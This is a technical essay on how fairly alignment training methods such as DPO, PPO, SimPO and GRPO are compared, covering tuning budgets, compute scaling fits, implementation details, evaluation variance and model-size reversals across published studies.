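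A team can estimate the whole curve from trials it has already run, but the result depends on the estimation method. Suppose four trials scored 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. To estimate the expected best score from two trials, Dodge and colleagues' formula averages over all ways of drawing two scores, including drawing the same one twice, and gives 0.513. Averaging only over pairs of different trials gives 0.533. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that Dodge and colleagues' formula gives estimates that are too low on average. In a simulation of two text classifiers with 25 trials each, the formula ranked the wrong classifier first for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

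A biased estimate can, however, be safer than an unbiased one. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, which suggests that low variance matters too. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) gives confidence bands for the whole curve. If the bands of two methods overlap widely at a given budget, the search hasn't shown which is better there.

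### Equal grids for seventeen algorithms

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tried to tune seventeen alignment algorithms equally. They tried three values for each of three hyperparameters, or 27 combinations per algorithm. Two of the hyperparameters, the learning rate and the weight of the KL penalty, had the same three values for every algorithm. The third was specific to the algorithm, and the team consulted the researchers who introduced the methods about what to try.

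The study trained 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a Google model, on two tasks. One was summarising Reddit posts, scored by either a learned reward model or a rule that combined word overlap and a length penalty. The other was giving helpful and harmless answers, scored by a learned reward model. The study took more than 3,500 training runs.

The top group consisted of IPO, DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE and best-of-N cloning. PPO was not in it. REINFORCE is an old algorithm that makes answers more probable in proportion to their reward, without PPO's clipping. Best-of-N cloning trains a model to imitate the best of several answers it has written. The DPO in this study learned online, so its good result doesn't directly support the usual offline version.

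This ranking compares the best runs from searches of a similar size. It doesn't show which algorithm a team should choose if it can try only two or three settings. The grid may also have suited some algorithms better than others. In 30 of the 45 best settings that Spangher and colleagues list, the learning rate was $10^{-7}$, the smallest value on the grid, so a smaller one might have raised some scores. Several other settings use a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which is not among the three stated values, so some algorithms may have had extra trials.

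Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that the models were small, that they explored few of the possible hyperparameters, and that some models earned high rewards by giving the same answer repeatedly. They add that concentrating on one algorithm might produce better results than their broad survey. Still, a reader with a similar model and task can start from their list of best settings, which takes one run instead of a whole search.

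### What happens away from the peak

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked how methods compare when they are tuned less well. They tested DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on one set of preferences about safety and helpfulness, tested it on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a reward model.

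At their best, the three methods did about equally well. SimPO's mean score was 2.7 per cent above DPO's, and LN-DPO's was 0.3 per cent above DPO's. Ahrabian and colleagues then compared runs at the 75th percentile, which did better than three quarters of the runs with the same method. DPO's performance dropped sharply, and it won 44 per cent of its direct comparisons with SimPO, down from 47.5 per cent when both methods were at their best. They recommend SimPO as the best starting point for a team that can't search widely.

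That advice depends on the ranges they searched. They tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, each with the same choices of learning rate and training length. The extra combinations gave SimPO more chances to reach a high peak, so its small lead in peak performance may be partly due to tuning.

At the 75th percentile, the choice of values matters more than the number of combinations. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the starting model, and DPO did better with smaller values of $\beta$. If the grid had left out the largest values, DPO's 75th percentile would probably have been higher, and a team that already knows to keep $\beta$ small has a better chance of a good run than the grid suggests. Ahrabian and colleagues did apply the same rule to all three methods, extending each range until scores levelled off or became extremely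 variable. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), even though they covered only one model and one pair of datasets.

### How scores grow with training compute

More compute can also mean training each model for longer, and the method that is ahead early in training may not stay ahead. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how reinforcement learning improves with compute. In most of the experiments they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems they had held back from the training set. They then fitted this curve to the results:

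$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $C$ is the training compute and $R(C)$ the pass rate at that point.
- $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

A method with a high ceiling can be slow to approach it. Suppose two hypothetical methods both have $R_0=0.2$ and $B=1$. The fast method has $A=0.50$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=1{,}000$ GPU-hours, and the slow method has $A=0.61$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=3{,}000$. Their curves cross where $0.30/(C+1{,}000)=0.41/(C+3{,}000)$, at about 4,450 GPU-hours.

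| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.303 |
| 4,450 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| 16,000 | 0.482 | 0.545 |
| 100,000 | 0.497 | 0.598 |

A team that stopped both runs at 4,000 GPU-hours would prefer the fast method, which could score 10 points lower than the other in a very long run.

Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the batch size. Larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The fitted curve had $A=0.610$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ with a batch size of 768, and $A=0.645$, $B=1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$ with a batch size of 2,048. If both runs start at 0.2, these curves cross at about 45,000 GPU-hours, more than ten times the length of the runs the team first used to compare most of its design choices.

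The fitted values are uncertain, though. Khatri and colleagues estimated an error of 0.02 in the ceiling from three repeated runs. If the lower ceiling were 0.02 higher and the upper one 0.02 lower, the larger batch would never overtake the smaller. Even so, the larger batch has further support, because the team trained with it for 100,000 GPU-hours and the pass rate followed the fitted curve.

Khatri and colleagues concluded that methods differ in their ceilings, but that many popular refinements mainly change how efficiently a model approaches its ceiling. In their early experiments, for example, the choice of loss and the numerical precision affected the ceiling, whereas different ways of normalising advantages performed similarly. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost all the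 versions had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. So a choice that raises the ceiling of one recipe may do little to raise another's, and a claim about a single component should specify the rest of the recipe.

These experiments trained only on mathematics, apart from one run on both mathematics and code. They are weak evidence about training on human preferences, where a reward model can be wrong in ways that a program checking arithmetic usually isn't. A model that learns to exploit those errors may get worse by human standards as training continues. Khatri and colleagues' curve can't represent such a decline, because it always rises when $A$ is above $R_0$.

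### Three meanings of a fair budget

A fair comparison could give both methods the same number of trials, give them the same compute, or test each at its best. These rules can produce different winners. Suppose that one run of method Y from the earlier example uses four times as much compute as one run of X, much as PPO uses more compute per run than DPO.

| Budget | Trials for X | Trials for Y | X's expected best | Y's expected best |
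|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial each | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Three trials each | 3 | 3 | 0.550 | 0.575 |
| 12 units of compute each | 12 | 3 | 0.585 | 0.575 |
| 16 units of compute each | 16 | 4 | 0.588 | 0.600 |
| Each at its best | unlimited | unlimited | 0.600 | 0.700 |

Giving both methods the same number of trials is a good way to test whether extra tuning explains a lead, provided that their runs take about the same amount of compute. But the same number of trials may search one method's settings less thoroughly than the other's. Five trials can cover five values of $\beta$ for DPO, but only a small part of the combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. A researcher who already knows roughly where the good values lie also needs fewer trials to find them.

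Equal compute is the more useful standard for a team choosing a method, because the team has to pay for every run. But it is hard to decide what to count. Reward-model training, answer generation and failed runs all use compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, counted pretraining as well. They trained small language models to play chess and looked for the best split of a fixed total between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent as the total grew. With a small total, a model did better with longer pretraining, even though this left less compute for reinforcement learning. A comparison that counted only the compute for reinforcement learning would not show this trade-off.

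Comparing methods at their best settings suits a laboratory with a very large budget, or a claim about what a loss can achieve in principle. But nobody can prove that a finite search has found the best setting, so a method's supporters can always ask for more trials, though this becomes a poor defence after many failures.

Ahrabian and colleagues describe a common practice that meets none of these standards. Researchers search for good settings for their new method but run the baseline at fixed default values, and readers often can't tell how much of the new method's lead came from the search. Dodge and colleagues recommend a set of details for papers to report, and none of the 50 papers they randomly chose from a 2018 conference reported them all.

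Publishing both methods' full curves of score against budget would let readers see which method does better at their own budget. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, also ask researchers to report how much compute the model uses when it answers and how often training reuses the same data. Without these details, readers may not be able to tell whether a higher score reflects a higher ceiling, faster progress or a change in how the researchers measured it.

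### When a fitted curve can replace a large run

If fitted curves were reliable, a team could compare methods at large budgets without paying for large runs. Khatri and colleagues tested this by fitting the curve to the early part of a run and then continuing the run. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 100,000, and a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a much larger model's run predicted its result at 45,000. These results are good evidence that a stable recipe's curve can be extrapolated to two or three times the compute used for the fit. They don't cover recipes that break down, such as the group's GRPO recipe, which became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers were cut off at the length limit.

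Short runs give little information about a method's ceiling. With $R_0=0.2$ and $B=1$, a method with $A=0.5$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}000$ has a pass rate of 0.250 at 2,000 GPU-hours, while one with $A=0.8$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=20{,}000$ has a pass rate of 0.255. Noise could easily hide that gap. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rates are 0.473 and 0.700. For this reason, Shen and colleagues did not estimate ceilings and instead fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute within the range they had observed.

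The choice of formula can matter more than the quality of the fit. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both Khatri's curve and a straight line of this kind to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. They then continued both runs to almost twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on code levelled off, as Khatri's curve predicts. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for average scores but much less so for coding and planning. A team that cares about coding or planning therefore can't rely on a good fit to its mathematics scores.

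Small runs can sometimes help with tuning as well. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games and predicted the best learning rate and batch size at ten times the compute. In one game, the predicted settings scored 32.0 and the best settings they tried scored 32.3. In the other, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8.

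Zheng and colleagues' predictions of performance worked at up to 100 times the compute, but only with a suitable measure. The average game score didn't grow smoothly, so they rated each agent by how often it outscored the others on the same game levels. Even then, the best model size in one game didn't always increase with compute, and they argue that predictable laws won't exist for every environment.

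Predicting the result of further hyperparameter trials also requires extra assumptions. Dodge and colleagues made no claims beyond the number of trials they had run. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) assumes that scores follow a simple shape near the best setting, which lets researchers extend a curve based on 48 trials to larger numbers of trials. That assumption won't help if the search hasn't yet come near a good setting.

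A fitted curve is most useful for comparing two alignment methods when one has clearly begun to level off far below the other. The gap of 0.11 between ceilings in the invented example is more than five times the error that Khatri and colleagues estimated. If the fitted ceilings are close, or the curves cross only beyond the data, the team needs at least one longer run of each method, preferably past the predicted crossing.

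## Whether the ranking survives a change of implementation

Two teams with the same budget, base model and data can still rank two methods differently because they implement the methods differently. Results depend on the loss, but also on how the program scales advantages, groups examples into batches, rounds numbers and grades answers. The dispute over DPO and PPO is the best-known case in which such details changed the ranking.

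### DPO against PPO

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, they reported that it performed as well as or better than PPO-based methods "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". It was also simpler to run, and developers soon used it to train many open models.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, pointed out a puzzle. DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks, yet ChatGPT and Claude, the most successful products, came from reward-model methods like PPO. They suspected that academic versions of PPO lacked something, so they took a program based on a public library, DeepSpeed-Chat, and added three details one at a time:

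- *Advantage normalisation* rescales the advantages, which keeps the size of the updates steadier.
- *A larger batch* bases each update on more answers than the original 64.
- *A moving reference model* replaces the frozen one with a running average of the model's recent weights. The KL penalty then holds the model near its recent self, not near the model after SFT.

Each version was compared with iterative DPO on APPS, a set of programming problems, using a 34-billion-parameter model. Iterative DPO trains on the model's own programs, which test cases have marked right or wrong. The scores are the percentage of problems solved within five attempts.

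| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Plain PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batch | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

On the introductory problems, plain PPO scored 16 points below iterative DPO, while PPO with all three implementation details scored 10 points above it. Adding advantage normalisation alone was enough to reverse the order. The details mattered much less in dialogue, where a separate reward model scored plain PPO at 0.706 and the full version at 0.718. Both versions beat DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678).

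Xu and colleagues also had a theoretical objection to DPO. Suppose the reference model gives answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never gives answer 3, and the data contain one preference, for answer 1 over answer 2. If the trained model gives answers 1 and 2 with probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is lowest whenever $b$ is zero. A model that gives answer 1 a tenth of the time and answer 3 the rest of the time therefore minimises the loss. PPO's objective excludes that model, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. The example shows only what DPO's loss permits, but in a small simulation DPO did raise the probability of one answer that was missing from the data, from 0.11 to 0.23.

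*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment? A Comprehensive Study* concludes that PPO surpassed the other methods "in all cases", which is too strong. In its safety experiments, iterative DPO produced safe answers slightly more often than PPO on both base models, though its answers were less helpful. On CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, the model trained with ordinary DPO solved no problems and wrote meaningless code. Such a complete failure could come from a badly chosen learning rate or $\beta$ as well as from the DPO loss.

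Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison with a different code base. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with each method on five preference datasets and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO averaged higher with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and by 0.7 points overall. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the effect of changing the dataset. When they trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, the averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

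PPO's overall lead also varied by skill. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one of five datasets. With that dataset, taken from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. DPO was slightly ahead with three of the other four.

PPO has more parts than DPO, and a poor choice for any of them can make it score below DPO. Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, where DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with a large reward model averaged 65.8. (A sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) When they added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training, its average fell to 58.9, which is lower than the model scored after SFT alone.

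These two studies used different code, so a fault in one library is unlikely to explain PPO's lead. They are less independent in other ways, because both teams used Llama models and models derived from them, and trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

In *Tulu 3* (2024), PPO with little tuning scored slightly below DPO on average, and the developers thought more tuning or compute might well raise PPO's score. But a PPO run took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with several processors each), while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many node-hours. They used DPO for preference training and kept PPO mainly for tasks where a program can check the answer.

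### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Neither PPO nor DPO has established a general lead. Shi and colleagues found that the winner depends on whether the reward model or the language model is the weaker part, which is a reason not to expect one. Developers often choose according to cost and the kind of data they have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends PPO when the model needs to explore online and DPO when there is a store of past feedback. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes research agents trained with DPO to avoid the expense of online reinforcement learning. The training used about 21,000 preference pairs, based on another model's scores of the agents' work.

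Part of the original dispute now seems to be about online and offline training. In the dialogue experiment from Xu's team, letting DPO learn from new answers closed about 60 per cent of the gap to PPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) isolates this factor more cleanly, with a summarising experiment that used DPO's loss throughout and changed only the source of the summaries. The online version generated two new summaries of each text in every round, and a reward model ranked them. The offline version trained for five epochs (passes through the data) on the first round's summaries. It soon stopped improving and then got worse, while the online version had a clearly higher win rate.

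Training on the model's own programs can't explain all of PPO's lead, because iterative DPO did the same and still scored worse on APPS than the SFT model. The evidence supports a narrower claim than either side first made. Well-implemented PPO can beat offline DPO slightly on broad benchmarks and by a lot on some programming tasks, but it uses many times the compute.

### Eight direct methods in a common form

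Some methods related to DPO differ from it in their training stages as well as their losses, which raises a similar problem. ORPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) combine SFT and preference training in one stage and have no $\beta$ that scales the preference score. If DPO beats ORPO, the reason could be the loss, the separate SFT stage or the chance to tune $\beta$.

Gorbatovski and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving every method two stages. They trained a model with SFT, then applied only the preference part of each loss, with a $\beta$ added where it was missing. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. For ORPO and ASFT, the score is the logarithm of the odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the answer's probability adjusted for length. The revised losses are

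$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l).$$

With $\beta=1$, the ASFT loss simplifies to $-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$. Its first term is already an SFT loss on the chosen answer, so the team suspected that the extra SFT term was redundant.

Switching to a two-stage form helped ORPO much more than ASFT. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the original form of ORPO won 14.8 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length. The two-stage form won 24.1 per cent, which is well within the margin of error of DPO's 23.4 per cent. ASFT improved only from 14.5 to 16.4 per cent. Tuning $\beta$ then added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the team's main experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model.

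In the main comparison, the team tried between six and eleven values of $\beta$ for each method. They also tried four learning rates for most methods, but only three for DPO and IPO on the Llama models, after lower rates had steadily worsened the results, and only one for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The table shows, for each method's best settings, the percentage of a 3-billion-parameter model's summaries that GPT-4o preferred to reference summaries, and the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests.

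| Method | Type of loss | Summaries, 3B | ArenaHard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

*Pairwise* losses depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, while *pointwise* losses push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. This distinction mattered more than any other difference between the losses. On ArenaHard, all four pairwise methods did better than all four pointwise ones, with averages of 20.1 and 15.3. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B, but there was no clear separation on the summaries or with a 3-billion-parameter model on general instructions. Scoring answers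 by log-odds rather than DPO's log-ratio made no consistent difference.

Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. Suppose the chosen answer scores 3, the rejected one scores 1, and $\beta=1$. Lowering both scores by 2 leaves the pairwise loss at 0.13, because the gap is the same, but cuts the pointwise loss from 1.36 to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore rewards the model for shifting all its scores on a prompt, even when their order is already right. The waste should matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones for either loss to do well.

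Eight methods are a small sample, and they differ in other ways too. Cal-DPO, for example, counts as pointwise although its loss also contains a pairwise term. The team therefore tested two more ways of scoring answers, each with both types of loss. The pairwise versions did better again, which is stronger evidence because little else differed. All these experiments used offline training, and the team warns that the result may not hold for online training.

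The rankings within the pairwise group are much less certain. The team writes that after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse. SimPO did score 2.5 points higher than DPO on ArenaHard, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is far smaller than the lead of "up to" 7.5 points that Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO on that benchmark.

### Differences in how programs score a model

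A finished model's score still depends on the program that tests it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this for nine models on mathematics problems. Two of its benchmarks, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

| What changed | Largest reported effect on a score |
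|---|---|
| Random seed used in testing | 15 points on AIME'24, 13 on AMC'23 |
| Temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token | 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

The differences between clusters remained after averaging over several seeds. Instruction-trained models also did worse without the prompt format used in their training, and a low limit on answer length hurt scores by cutting off long solutions.

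Testing both models with the same software doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy. One model scored 26.6 in both, while the other scored 22.2 in lighteval and 17.7 in evalchemy. The gap between them doubled from 4.4 to 8.9 points. Chance may explain some of the change, since each score was an average over only three seeds.

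The team then retested published models under one standard procedure, with ten seeds for the small benchmarks. The developers of Open-RS had reported that reinforcement learning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the retest, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME'24, and the model they started from scored 28.7. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, kept a clear lead over it, with 37.0 on AIME'24 and 30.3 against 22.3 on the following year's questions. Poor testing had therefore created some, but not all, of the apparent gains from reinforcement learning.

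### One name for different methods

Some conflicts between studies arise because the same name refers to different methods. For example, Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO, a loss for reinforcement learning, for their ScaleRL recipe after finding that it gave a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. But when Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a loss also called CISPO, the share of GSM8K problems it solved fell from 31.16 to 5.23 per cent.

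In ScaleRL, each token $y_t$ contributes

$$\operatorname{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\epsilon_{\max})\big)\,\hat A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t).$$

- $\rho_t$ is the token's probability in the current model divided by its probability in the model that wrote it.
- $\epsilon_{\max}$ is a cap on that ratio.
- $\hat A$ is the answer's advantage.
- $\operatorname{sg}$ tells the program to treat the capped ratio as a constant when it calculates the gradient.

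CISPO caps each token's weight, but every token still affects training. If a token in a good answer has become 50 per cent more probable, PPO with a 20 per cent limit stops raising its probability, while CISPO continues to raise it with a weight of 1.5 or the cap, whichever is lower.

Li describes CISPO as a "sentence-level GRPO variant with per-token ratio clipping" and restricts the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. In Li's CISPO runs, 73 to 85 per cent of the ratios hit a limit and the KL divergence was not a valid number, which suggests a numerical failure. The studies also used models of different sizes and different numbers of answers per prompt. The score of 5.23 per cent is therefore good evidence that Li's implementation failed, but weak evidence about the loss in ScaleRL.

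The name "DPO" is ambiguous too. Spangher and colleagues trained it online in their ranking of seventeen algorithms, while most other studies train it offline. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) calls DPO and IPO "purely offline", then adds online exploration to DPO to make a comparison fairer. Even "PPO" can refer to different objectives, because a moving reference model changes what the KL penalty measures. A comparative claim is easier to check if it includes the loss, the source of the training answers and the reference model as well as the method's name.

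### Numerical precision and random seeds

Rounding can matter as much as the choice of loss. In large reinforcement learning systems, one program generates the answers and another trains the model. Because they round differently, the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. A difference of 0.2 in a token's log-probability makes the ratio of the two probabilities, $\rho_t$, equal to 1.22, which would exceed a 20 per cent clipping limit even though the model hasn't changed.

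Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs. The estimated ceiling on the pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the 0.02 margin of error. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a much larger one. A team comparing loss functions at low precision might therefore be measuring how well each one tolerates rounding errors.

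Li's repeated runs were identical because Li's program didn't supply a seed, so PyTorch used its default of 0. With this fault, DPO scored 51.18 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model in every run. After the fix, three seeds gave 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22, while SimPO's score fell from 43.44 to an average of 38.67. The five methods Li retested stayed in the same order, but the gap between DPO and SimPO grew from 7.7 points to 10.4.

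The fault also casts some doubt on Li's larger comparison of 20 DPO variants. Twelve of them ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, which suggests that their runs were identical. Yet Li reports that every variant's accuracy varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Identical models should get identical scores in this test, because they always chose the most probable token. Unless the testing hardware or software caused the variation, it remains unexplained, and the significance tests rely on it.

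### What a shared code base can settle

Li put all 51 methods into one code base to eliminate "codebase-as-confound". If every method uses the same data loader and scoring program, one method can't win because its developers had better ones. But the study still contains only one implementation of each loss, with one set of default values, and an error in either affects every run of that method.

SimPO trains a model to make the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceed the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept this ratio at 0.5 on the 8-billion-parameter model, as Meng and colleagues recommend, so the chosen answer's tokens should be about 1.6 times as probable, on average, as the rejected answer's. Li set $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a ratio of 5, which raises the target to about 148 times. These values may help explain SimPO's poor score on the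 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they can't be the whole explanation, since SimPO did best on Li's largest model with the same values.

To find out whether a method's lead comes from its code, a team needs at least two implementations of each method, preferably by different people. Suppose DPO scores 58 and 60 in two libraries, and a new loss scores 62 and 65. The new loss's lower score still beats DPO's higher one, so its lead doesn't depend on either library. If the new loss had scored 57 and 65, the scores would depend more on the library than on the method.

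Some checks need almost no training. DPO's loss should equal $\log 2$ before the first update. In reinforcement learning, $\rho_t$ should equal 1 for every token if the model hasn't changed since it generated the answers. Two implementations of the same loss should give nearly the same gradients for the same model and batch. These checks would catch a wrong formula or a numerical mismatch, but not an unsuitable margin for SimPO, because a program can calculate the loss correctly with badly chosen values. To look for that kind of problem, a team can first try to match a score that the method's developers published, using their model, data and settings.

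## Whether the ranking survives a change of model, task or measure

Two teams with the same budget and code can still disagree about which method is better if one trains a small model on arithmetic and the other trains a large model on conversation. Most papers vary only one or two features of the experimental setup. Li's OXRL study, published in March 2026, varied both model size and task in about 240 training runs.

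### Eight algorithms at four model sizes

Li started from four of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The eight algorithms were SFT, four direct preference methods and three forms of GRPO. Of the three forms, SGRPO applies its loss token by token, GSPO applies it to whole answers, and CISPO is the one whose implementation failed. The training data came from GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. SFT used the benchmark's own solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of model-generated answers. The table gives the percentage of 1,319 test problems that each model solved.

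| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

Li tested five methods at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. SimPO scored lowest of the five at the smaller size and highest at the larger, while SFT fell from first to last. Li attributes the reversal to model size and advises teams to test methods at the size they intend to deploy.

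The rank of SGRPO, which trains online, also changed with model size. It was 2 points behind the best method at 0.5 billion parameters but 3.6 points ahead of the next best at 1.5 billion. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes. SGRPO needed two processors per run, and Li didn't try it on the two largest models, so its lead may not hold at those sizes.

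SimPO ranked last among the five methods at every size up to 3 billion parameters, so it rose only between 3 and 7 billion, where something else changed besides size.

### What else could explain SimPO's rise

All the 7-billion-parameter runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices to save memory. The main runs at smaller sizes trained all the weights. To test whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also used it at 3 billion parameters. SFT scored 18.0 with LoRA and 18.4 without, DPO scored 16.0 and 14.4, and SimPO scored 6.9 both times. SimPO was still last, so LoRA alone doesn't put it first.

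This test was a sensible way to tell the explanations apart, but its result is less certain than it looks. In the original full-training runs, before the seed fault was fixed, SFT scored 18.04 and SimPO 6.90, the same as with LoRA. One more correct answer changes a score by 0.08 points, so two exact ties in three comparisons are unlikely by chance, and the two kinds of run may not have differed as intended. LoRA could also matter only in the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, which Li did not have the hardware to train in full.

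The scoring rule is another possible explanation. *Strict* matching counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format, while *flexible* matching extracts a number from whatever the model wrote. The table compares the two rules on the original 3-billion-parameter runs.

| Method | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
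| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 3 billion parameters, SFT raised the model's score by 7 points under strict matching but lowered it by 19 points under flexible matching. Strict matching had failed to credit most of what the model could do before SFT. At 7 billion, SimPO ranked first of five methods under strict matching but fourth under flexible matching, and its lead over SFT shrank from 9.4 points to 0.7.

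Li thinks formatting is part of the explanation, and suggests that methods without a reference model learn it more easily. That may be right, but the claim would then be about presenting answers rather than solving problems. Oddly, SimPO also scored lower under the looser rule, which could happen if the model wrote more numbers after its marked answer and the rule picked up one of those.

SimPO's first place is uncertain even under the strict rule. It leads DPO by 26 problems, or 2.0 points, and the choice of test problems alone gives that lead a standard error of about 1.4 points. Li didn't repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing the seed fault, so nobody knows how much these scores vary between training runs.

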